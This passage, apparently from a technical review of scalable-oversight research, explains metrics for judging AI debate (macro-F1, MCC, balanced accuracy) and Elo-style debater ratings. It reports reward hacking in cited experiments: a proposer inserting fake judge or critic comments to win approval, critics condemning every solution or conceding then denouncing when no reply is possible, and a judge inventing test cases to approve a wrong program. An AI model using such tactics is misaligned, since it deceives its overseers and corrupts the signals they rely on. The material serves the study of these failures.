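| Answer is correct | True positive (*TP*) | False negative (*FN*), or false rejection |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (*FP*), or false approval | True negative (*TN*) |

The F1 score measures how well the judge handles one kind of answer. For correct answers, it combines the share of approvals that were deserved with the share of correct answers that the judge approved. For wrong answers, it does the same with rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two:

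*F1*(correct) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*F1*(wrong) = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

macro-F1 = ½ [*F1*(correct) + *F1*(wrong)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1 when every verdict is right.

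Suppose a model proposes 100 answers and 88 are correct. Judge A approves all 100. Judge B approves 76 of the 88 correct answers and 4 of the 12 wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| *TP*, *FN*, *FP*, *TN* | 88, 0, 12, 0 | 76, 12, 4, 8 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| F1 for correct answers | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.43 |

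Judge A makes fewer mistakes than Judge B, 12 against 16, but its verdicts carry no information, and a developer who used them as rewards would reward every answer equally. A model trained on Judge B's verdicts would learn something.

The formula for judge A's MCC gives zero divided by zero. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of ways to evaluate clinical AI models, notes that the coefficient may be undefined when two cells of the matrix are empty. In that case, the MCC is usually counted as 0.

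### The mix of right and wrong answers

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC because it is high only when the judge does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. However, both the MCC and macro-F1 still depend on the share of answers that are correct. For example, a judge who approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones gets a macro-F1 of 0.70 and an MCC of 0.41 if half the answers are correct. If 90% are correct, the same judge's macro-F1 falls to 0.61 and the MCC to 0.28, while accuracy rises from 70% to 78%.

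Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a measure that stays the same. With *h* for the share of correct answers that the judge approves and *d* for the share of wrong ones,

balanced accuracy = ½ [*h* + (1 − *d*)]

This is the formula for judge accuracy in a consultancy with evenly assigned sides. It gives 70% in both of the cases above, and 50% for any judge who approves everything. A closely related measure, Youden's *J*, is *h* − *d*.

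Collot and colleagues also show why *h* − *d* matters to anyone who uses a judge to compare models. If a share *x* of a model's answers is correct, the judge approves a share

*y* = *d* + (*h* − *d*)*x*

If one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another and *h* − *d* (the judge's approval rate for correct answers minus its rate for incorrect ones) is 0.4, the judge will approve the better model's answers only 4 points more often. They also recommend looking at the confusion matrix, since one number can't show whether a judge approves too many answers or too few.

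Another weakness of macro-F1 is that it depends on how often a judge approves answers, which matters when comparing debate with consultancy. If half the answers are correct, a judge who approves a random half of them scores 0.50, and one who approves a random 90% scores 0.40. A format that makes judges approve fewer answers can therefore raise macro-F1 without making them any better at telling right from wrong.

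### Debate as a check on false approvals

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for their proposer–critic debates because accuracy can hide whether a judge's mistakes are false approvals or false rejections. This matters because a consultant who defends a solution makes the judge more likely to approve it, whether or not it is correct. They compared debate with open consultancy for five pairs of models. The table gives false approvals as a share of all verdicts.

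| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy → debate | False approvals, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Programming | 0.69 → 0.83 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.77 → 0.91 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.62 → 0.77 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Programming | 0.78 → 0.79 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.74 → 0.74 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

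Debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 for the first three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. The experiment could reliably detect gains of about 0.03 with gpt-oss and 0.05 with the smaller Qwen pair, so smaller gains are still possible.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false approvals. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge approved roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate. False rejections hardly changed. If the verdicts serve as rewards, reducing false approvals is more valuable than reducing false rejections.

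However, the direction of the improvement depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues also had judges read a solution with no defence. On its own, the Opus judge wrongly rejected 21% of solutions. When it also saw the critic's opening assessment, false rejections fell to under 1%, while false approvals rose from 16% to 19%. The critic mostly persuaded the judge to accept correct solutions it would otherwise have rejected.

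The gains do not seem to be an artefact of macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues later calculated that judges of the larger Qwen model would have scored 0.50 in debate and 0.49 in consultancy if they had approved answers at random, as often as they actually did. The difference between these scores accounts for about one of the 14 points gained. For the three successful pairs, balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points and plain accuracy by 8 to 11.

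The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers originally prompted the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own checks. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain shrank from 14 points to 7, because the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate. The researchers treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap. When the researchers replaced the judge with the debater's own model, the gain was 3 points under the original prompt and 2 under the simpler one, though the 2-point gain could be chance.

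### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so that advantage alone was not enough.

In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when reading the solution alone, and the judge's macro-F1 after debate came within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was barely better than the judge. The judges in those two pairs also did less checking after a critic had spoken. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved real verification fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate.

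In one gpt-oss transcript, for example, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero, although the actual program had no such rule. The judge then declared the critic mistaken and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairs are too few to establish the condition, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both parts of the condition held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether a judge who checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself. The debater and judge also came from the same developer in every pair. The verification figures come from a single model that read the transcripts, and no human checked its labels.

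In a later extension to mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it read the solution with no defence, 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy. Debate therefore beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse. The larger Qwen judge did improve with debate, from 0.64 with the solution alone to 0.69.

### Reward hacking as a falling correlation

All of those models were fixed. Once a developer trains a model on a judge's approval, the judge's error rates can change even if the judge does not, because the model learns which answers the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues studied this in their 2026 experiment by training a model on a weaker judge's votes on its mathematics solutions. They kept the judge frozen, and it read no critique in the single-player baseline.

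They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC as training continues. This definition covers both a proposer who gets wrong answers approved and a critic who gets right answers rejected. A change in the share of correct answers can also shift the MCC, but that effect was probably small in this experiment. For the judge who approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a rise in that share from 66% to 74%, about the range seen in debate training, lowers the MCC by only 0.02.

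In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily as approval rose, while accuracy peaked and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

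With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was about two points higher than the baseline's, which amounts to recovering 45% of the performance gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

They based this on three baseline runs and four debate runs. They calculated a 0.9987 probability that debate has the higher peak by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the estimate overconfident. The critics were also less honest than the stable MCC might suggest. Even when the prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, they learned in training to attack and to quibble over wording, because they were rewarded only for a rejection. The results reported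 here also depended on limiting the length of critiques.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues, in which debate training improved the answers while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than that of a model trained without a critic. But in the longer version of their debate, the judge's verdicts became far less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

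The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it was correct. In the longer version, where it spoke twice, it would first agree that the solution was correct and then denounce it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but took longer.

A proposer could learn mathematics even from a judge who rejected most correct solutions, because the training compared several attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. Correct attempts score higher on average as long as the judge approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. The signal depends on *h* − *d*, which can stay positive even when *h* is low.

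Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the task. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems, and its trainers had limited the length of its reasoning, perhaps to leave it room to improve. The results from Wells and colleagues are also preliminary. They come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

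Kenton and colleagues found similar gaps between the accuracy of answers and verdicts in their own experiments with a weaker judge, which they created by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. When they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, the proposer soon stopped following this instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. However, the critic kept inventing errors, the judge kept accepting them, and the MCC was lower than in ordinary debate.

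The made-up figures below show how the measures can diverge. The proposer's reward is the share of its answers that the judge approves, calculated from the formula for *y*.

| | Answers correct | *h* | *d* | Proposer's reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| Proposer learns to fool the judge | 65% | 95% | 75% | 88% | 71% | 0.29 |
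| Critic learns to fool the judge | 80% | 45% | 20% | 40% | 52% | 0.20 |

The answers get worse in the second row and better in the third, but judging by reward alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. Measuring only answer accuracy would miss the critic's deception in the third row, which matters if anyone plans to rely on the verdicts or critiques after training. The MCC falls in both rows, so it doesn't show whether the answers are improving.

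On the tasks debate is meant for, a developer can see only the reward. They could check the other columns on a small set of questions with known answers, but *d* will be hard to estimate if most of the proposed answers are correct.

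## Rating debaters by persuasiveness

Researchers who want more persuasive debaters have to score the debaters as well as the judge. Win rate is the obvious score, but it depends on the opponents. In Khan and colleagues' tournament of 20 debaters, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that used the best of 16 drafts won 52.0% of its debates and finished second, while a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism won 53.6% and finished twelfth. The GPT-4-Turbo version had faced the other four debaters in the top five. The Claude version had won 86.5% of its debates against the last-place debater, but only 42.6% of its other debates.

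A rating corrects for this. Each debater gets one number, and the difference between two debaters' numbers predicts how often one beats the other.

### The Elo formula and the Bradley–Terry model

Elo ratings come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first debater's expected win rate is

*W* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Solving for the difference gives

*E*₁ − *E*₂ = 400 log₁₀ [*W* / (1 − *W*)]

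A win rate of 60% corresponds to a rating gap of 400 log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points, and a win rate of 80% to a gap of 400 log₁₀ 4, or about 241. Chess federations update a player's rating after each game, but debate researchers usually fit all the ratings at once when the debates are over, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the result.

Statisticians know the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each debater a strength *s* and sets the first debater's win rate at *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂). If we write each strength as *e*^β, this becomes

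*W* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(β₂ − β₁))

Since 10^*x* equals *e*^(*x* ln 10), the two formulas agree when *E* = 400β / ln 10, or about 174β. Scores from either method can therefore be converted to the other without losing information. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models as judges, uses this conversion.

The 400 is arbitrary too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes both the base of 10 and the 400 as historical conventions from chess. Khan and colleagues use 400, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) give 500 in their appendix.

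| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap | Elo gap with 400 | Elo gap with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 88 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 | 184 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 | 301 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 477 |

Unless the 500 is a misprint, multiplying Kenton and colleagues' rating gaps by 0.8 puts them on the same scale as the other study's. Without this conversion, the gaps between their debaters look 25% too large.

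### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built their debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters differed in the number of drafts per argument (1 to 32) and in whether a critic suggested changes.

Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format chess organisers use when there are too many players for everyone to meet. Pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches. The researchers started from a rough ranking based on smaller tournaments, and in each round they paired each debater with the nearest-ranked opponent it had not yet met. A match covered 291 questions, and each debater defended both answers to every question, which makes 582 debates. The debater with more wins got one point, and they re-sorted the ranking before the next round.

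The researchers had planned five rounds but stopped after four, because the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth round would have cost more than it was worth. The four rounds included 40 matches and about 23,000 debates, compared with about 111,000 debates for a full tournament.

The reduction in matches is larger than the loss of information, because close matches provide more information about the gap between two debaters than lopsided ones. The information in one verdict is proportional to *W*(1 − *W*), which is 0.25 in an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. The drawback is that few matches pair debaters near the top of the list with those near the bottom. Only two of the 40 matches put a GPT-4-Turbo debater against a GPT-3.5-Turbo one, so the estimated gap between those groups depends largely on indirect comparisons through matches with the Claude debaters.

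With only four debaters, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, six matches cover every pairing.

A Swiss tournament also needs a rule for deciding who won each match. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, a debater that won 50.4% of a match got the same point as one that won 86.5%. This affected the later pairings but not the ratings, which they calculated from the win rates. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a Swiss tournament that instead adds up the logarithms of the judge's probabilities over four versions of a debate. This rule makes finer distinctions, but one confident verdict can outweigh the other three. If the judge gives a debater 60% in three versions and 1% in the fourth, the debater loses the match. Model judges are often overconfident, so this seems a real risk.

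### Fitting the ratings

With 20 debaters and 40 matches, no set of ratings will reproduce every win rate exactly. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise the squared error:

Σ (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

Kenton and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which looks for the ratings under which the observed results would have been most probable. They minimised

−Σ (observed win rate) × log(predicted win rate)

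Squared error and maximum likelihood differ most on lopsided matches. Suppose a debater wins 50% of its debates against an opponent rated 0 and 80% against an opponent rated −400, with equal numbers of debates. The first result suggests a rating of 0, but a debater rated 0 should beat the second opponent 91% of the time. Squared error gives the debater a rating of −25, and maximum likelihood gives it −55. The curve relating rating to win probability is flat at high win rates, so changing the debater's rating barely changes the squared error for the lopsided match. The squared-error rating therefore depends mostly on the even match.

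Kenton and colleagues switched to maximum likelihood because it worked better with small numbers of games. They had 512 debates between five debaters, or about 51 for each pair if the debates were spread evenly. The standard error of a win rate over 51 debates is about 7 percentage points, or about 49 rating points on the 400 scale for an even match. For one of Khan and colleagues' matches, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, or 14 rating points, so the choice of method probably made less difference to their ratings. Maximum likelihood is still the better default, since it uses the data more efficiently and has no false minima where the fitting program can get stuck.

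Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the experimenter has to fix one debater's rating. Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1, writing a single draft, to 0. A rating of 141 then means that a debater should beat single-draft Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the debater is in absolute terms.

Khan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the ratings with a bootstrap. They drew new samples at random from their own results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratings 1,000 times. If several questions share a story, the bootstrap should sample whole stories. The spread of the recalculated ratings gives an interval for each debater except the reference debater, whose rating is always 0. Chance variation in the reference debater's matches affects the other debaters' ratings instead.

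Khan and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating, and got the same rankings. Its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.989 with the Elo ratings for every judge. The choice of rating system can matter more when the pool of debaters changes. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which uses debates to compare models, adding a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to a pool of eleven models moved the top model's TrueSkill score by 2.6 points and most of the others by less than half a point. Some Bradley–Terry scores moved much more.

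TrueSkill's ratings shift less than Bradley–Terry's when a new debater joins, which makes TrueSkill more convenient for a growing league table but not necessarily more accurate. If the Bradley–Terry model described the debaters well and there were plenty of data, a newcomer would hardly change the gaps between the existing debaters' ratings. A large shift is a sign that the data are thin or the model fits badly, and a system whose ratings shift less can hide these problems.

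### Separate ratings for the correct and incorrect sides

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides, because an overall rating doesn't show whether a debater is better at defending the truth or a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues did the same by treating their five debaters as ten players. With these ratings, a debater's win rate on the correct side depends on its correct-side rating and its opponent's incorrect-side rating.

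These ratings are comparable only if the right debaters have met. Take debaters X and Y from the earlier example. X wins 80% of the debates in which it has the correct answer, and Y wins 60% of those in which Y has it. Write X_C and X_I for X's ratings on the correct and incorrect sides, and likewise for Y. The results give two equations:

X_C − Y_I = 241

Y_C − X_I = 70

The equations have no rating in common, so we could add 100 points to both X_C and Y_I without changing either prediction, although X would look far better at telling the truth and Y far better at lying. We therefore can't learn from debates between X and Y, however many there are, whether X_C is higher than X_I or whether it is higher than Y_C.

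Part of the answer is available. Adding the equations gives

(X_C − X_I) + (Y_C − Y_I) = 311

so the two debaters' advantages from having the correct answer add up to 311 points. How the total divides between X and Y remains unknown.

A third debater, Z, can settle it. Suppose that Z, when it has the correct answer, wins 65% of its debates against Y and 55% against X. These results give Z_C − Y_I = 108 and Z_C − X_I = 35. Now there is a chain from X's correct side to its incorrect side:

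X_C − X_I = (X_C − Y_I) − (Z_C − Y_I) + (Z_C − X_I) = 241 − 108 + 35 = 168

X's advantage is 168 points, which leaves 143 for Y.

Every match in such a chain links one debater's correct side to another debater's incorrect side, so a chain that returns to its first debater ends on the opposite side only after an odd number of matches. Three debaters who all meet each other are therefore enough to make the ratings comparable. If four debaters form a ring and each meets only its two neighbours, the ratings fall into two groups with no match between them. Self-play links a debater's two sides directly, because it sets X_C against X_I. If matches connect all the debaters in a tournament, one cycle with an odd number of matches or one set of self-play debates makes every rating comparable.

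Khan and colleagues' tournament passes this test. Its matches connect all 20 debaters and include nine groups of three in which every pair met, so the correct-side and incorrect-side ratings are on the same scale even though no debater met its own copy. The condition is easy to miss in a smaller experiment, because a fitting program will return four precise-looking ratings for two debaters even if the data don't determine them.

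Carro and colleagues give each debater two ratings, one for when it argues for its prior belief and one for when it argues against it. Two debaters can be enough to make all four ratings comparable. When they share a belief, one argues for it and the other against it, so the debate compares one debater's "for" rating with the other's "against" rating. When they disagree, both argue for what they believe or both argue against it, and these debates connect the two pairs of ratings.

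The overall rating differs from the average of the two separate ratings. X's average win rate against Y is 60%, which gives an overall gap of 70 points, but the average of X's two ratings is 85 points above the average of Y's. Win rate doesn't rise in a straight line with the rating gap, so averaging the win rates first shrinks the gap, and it shrinks more when the correct side has a large advantage.

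### What a single number assumes

Elo ratings assume that persuasiveness is a single skill, so they can't represent cycles among debaters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. These ratings could wrongly suggest that the debaters are evenly matched, even though each regularly beats one of the others.

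None of the nine trios in Khan and colleagues' tournament formed a cycle under any of the three judges. The sizes of the win rates also fit the formula. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo using the best of eight drafts won 55.6% of the time against its best-of-four version, which won 57.9% against the best-of-two version. The formula predicts that best-of-eight would beat best-of-two 63.3% of the time, and it won 61.7%. In all nine trios, the prediction was within four percentage points of the actual win rate, which is about the error that chance would produce.

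This test is limited because seven of the nine trios consist of versions of a single model, which probably differ mainly in quality. A cycle seems more likely between models with different styles, but the Swiss system produced few such trios. For example, one model might be good at exposing bad quotations and another at telling a coherent story.

A second assumption is that there are no ties. A judge who has to pick a side can't declare a tie, but experimenters sometimes show each debate twice with the answers swapped. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, each debater gets one win, which is close to a tie. Suppose a judge does this in 40% of debates and prefers the stronger debater in 80% of the rest. The stronger debater's overall win rate is then 68%, and the rating gap shrinks from 241 points to 131 because the judge is paying less attention to the debaters, even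 though they are no closer in skill.

The formula also treats every question as equally difficult. Khan and colleagues state that their definition of "more persuasive" assumes debaters perform equally well across all questions. Having each debater defend both answers removes the advantage of getting the easier one, but one-sided questions still affect the ratings. If the judge always picks the correct answer on half the questions, both debaters win half of those debates. A debater who wins 80% of debates on the remaining questions then wins 65% overall, which shrinks the rating gap from 241 points to 108.

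Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where debaters' ratings were closer together on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge than on tasks with a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depended less on the debaters when they could see everything themselves. A 100-point gap on one set of questions is therefore not equivalent to a 100-point gap on another. Khan and colleagues at least used the same 291 questions for every match, so no debater's matches had a more favourable mix of questions than another's.

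### Ratings depend on the judge

A rating measures how well a debater persuades a particular judge. After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. These two models and the original judge agreed on the winner of 33 of the 40 matches, but not on the margins. The margins differed widely, for example, in the Claude debater's easy win over the last-place debater.

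| Judge | Claude debater's win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 323 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.7% | 227 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 151 |

Over the whole tournament, stronger judges produced a wider range of ratings, which Khan and colleagues attribute to stronger judges being better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one may therefore widen the gaps between debaters' ratings even if the debaters haven't changed. Judges can also differ in how much they prefer long arguments, a preference that raises the ratings of debaters who write them.

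The ranking of debaters also changed with the judge. Claude 2.1 using the best of 16 drafts came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4-Turbo having also picked the drafts. A debater whose arguments were selected by one judge will tend to do better with that judge, and part of its rating may not carry over to others.

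Judges might also favour models like themselves. Kenton and colleagues suspected this when both of their judges, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, rated GPT-3.5 lower than they expected from its general capabilities. The Pro 1.0 judge also gave a relative boost to Gemma 7B, another Google model. But GPT-3.5 may be a worse debater than its general capabilities suggest, and because both judges came from one family, the results don't show which explanation is right. Khan and colleagues used judges from two families and found no clear sign of favouritism. Their Claude judge ranked the best-of-16 Claude debater lower than their GPT-4-Turbo judge did.

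Human supervisors need to know whether ratings from model judges predict what persuades people. Khan and colleagues had people judge three debaters in debates and consultancies: versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose average ratings across the model judges were 141, 79 and −60. The GPT-4-Turbo version was clearly more persuasive to people than the other two. The Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo versions gave very similar results, although their ratings were 139 points apart and the top two only 62. With a 139-point gap, the Claude version would be expected to beat the GPT-3.5-Turbo version 69% of the time.

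Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. They are probably right, but their evidence is indirect. The three debaters never faced each other before human judges, and the top one argued about different questions from the other two. Rating debaters by how well they persuade people would require a tournament with human judges.

Differences between human and model ratings are easier to measure outside formal debate. *JudgeArena* recalculated the Elo ratings of 20 chatbots from 2,000 comparisons, using a model in place of the human voters. The new ratings differed from the human-based ratings by 54 points on average. If two chatbots were equally popular with people, an error of that size in one rating would predict that one of them wins 58% of the time instead of 50%.

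Stronger judge models do not necessarily score debates more like people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people scored the same debate speeches. Qwen-72B agreed with the human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other, but the much smaller Qwen-7B agreed with them more than GPT-4o did. Strong models also tended to give lower scores than people did. Lower scores alone need not distort a debater's rating, since a judge that lowers every score equally still picks the same winners.

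Using several judges makes a rating depend less on one model's preferences, but it can reveal how little the judges agree. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a jury of models judged 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The debates had no correct answers to check against, so the researchers couldn't tell which jurors were right.

Engels and colleagues treated debate as a game between the judge and the debaters, and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. Debater ratings varied widely in Khan and colleagues' tournament, but the two results are compatible because the studies' debater "Elo" ratings measure different abilities. In Khan and colleagues'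 tournament, a debater gained points by beating another debater, while in Engels and colleagues' game it gained them by beating the judge.

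## Relating debater ratings to judge accuracy

A rating shows which debaters win, but anyone who plans to train debaters to win also needs to know how the judge's accuracy changes as the debaters improve. Researchers usually check this with a scatter plot in which each point is one debater. The horizontal axis shows the debater's overall rating, and the vertical axis shows the judge's accuracy when that debater argues against a copy of itself. If the points rise from left to right, the judge tends to be more accurate when the debaters are more persuasive.

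An upward slope would be useful because computing an overall rating requires no labels. A developer who trusted the slope could reward debaters for winning and expect judge accuracy to rise, even on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Khan and colleagues made the best-known version of this plot with their 20 debaters. They took the ratings from the tournament, then ran each debater against itself on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge throughout. Judge accuracy rose strongly with rating. They suggest that training models to win debates may therefore produce more truthful outcomes, but they consider the result only weak evidence that debate brings out the truth under optimal play.

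### Overall rating and the gap between sides

Write *C* and *I* for a debater's correct-side and incorrect-side ratings. In self-play both ratings belong to the same debater, and the correct side's win rate is the judge's accuracy, so the rating formula becomes

*A* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

Accuracy depends only on the gap *C* − *I*. Debater X in the earlier example had a gap of 168 points, which gives a self-play accuracy of 72%.

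A plot of accuracy against this gap would rise even if persuasiveness were unrelated to truth, because the gap is accuracy in different units. Points could stray from the curve only because of noise, a change of questions or a poorly fitting rating model, so the plot would test little besides the rating model.

The overall rating is different, because it can go up without the gap changing. It is close to the average of *C* and *I*, so a debater can gain 200 points in several ways:

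| | *C* | *I* | Average | Gap | Self-play accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debater | 50 | −50 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 250 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves more on the correct side | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 76% |
| Improves more on the incorrect side | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50% |

If accuracy rises with overall rating, the debaters match the pattern in the third row. They have become better at defending both correct and wrong answers, but have improved more at defending correct ones.

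Khan and colleagues also plotted the gap itself against overall rating, and the gap grew as the rating rose. The formula converts one plot into the other, so this is not a second finding. The self-play debates show that the pattern also holds on new questions.

Concessions can't explain the slope within one model, because they raise judge accuracy but lower a debater's overall rating. This argument is weaker between models, because a strong model could concede more often than a weak one and still have a higher rating.

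### A weaker slope on more tasks

Kenton and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 in two setups, one using a single draft and the other the best of four. They calculated the ratings from 512 pairings, judged by Gemini Pro 1.5. These debates had only opening arguments, with no replies.

The debaters generally did better when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage grew slightly with overall rating on tasks with a hidden text but showed no clear trend on the others. Judge accuracy also rose with rating on the hidden-text tasks, while on the rest the debaters differed little in either rating or judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and suspect that the stronger result may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

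Their data are limited, though. If eight text tasks contributed equally, each debater defended the correct answer only about 38 times on the hidden-text tasks, so its win rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. An experiment this small could miss a fairly strong trend in the gap. Ratings from opening arguments also leave out rebuttal, the skill that is supposed to favour the truth. So the weaker trend is only mild evidence against the stronger one.

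When Kenton and colleagues compared Gemini Pro 1.5 with itself, choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise its rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate, because choosing the best draft stands in for training. Khan and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose as their debaters chose from more drafts, although GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off beyond 16 drafts.

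### One model during training

Arnesen and colleagues compared checkpoints of one Llama-3-8B model, which are versions saved during training, instead of different models. As training went on, the model's estimated chance of beating an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

That is a small gain in accuracy given the large gain in debating skill. The final model beat the initial one 82.5% of the time, a rating difference of 269 points. Average accuracy over all checkpoints was 77%, so suppose it rose from 75% to 79%. The rating gap between the two sides then grew by only 39 points, so *C* rose by about 290 and *I* by about 250. This calculation is rough because Arnesen and colleagues decided each win on the judge's average confidence over both assignments, which exaggerates rating differences. But training almost certainly made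 the model much better at defending wrong answers, almost as much as it did for correct ones.

Judge accuracy rose significantly with debater skill on both easier and harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues split the questions by whether the initial model picked the right answer when it could choose. The judge was right on 82.5% of the easier questions and 65.7% of the harder ones.

They also trained a consultant and tested it in three formats:

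| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy, all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One consultant for each answer, in separate sessions with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants together, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Accuracy did not rise with the consultant's skill in any of the three formats. In the table, debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Seven of those points come from the judge hearing the case for both answers and comparing them directly, which leaves two for replies and any difference in training. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions.

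A further experiment isolated the effect of training by giving each side a single speech. In this format, debate and double consultancy produce the same kind of transcript, so they differ only in how the models learned to argue. Judges were equally accurate with the initial versions of the debate and consultancy models. In the second half of training, they were significantly more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint except the last.

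Arnesen and colleagues think that training a model against an opponent discourages shoddy tactics, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one. In the two-speech format, their trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial version did. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first.

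### Why consultancy slopes downward

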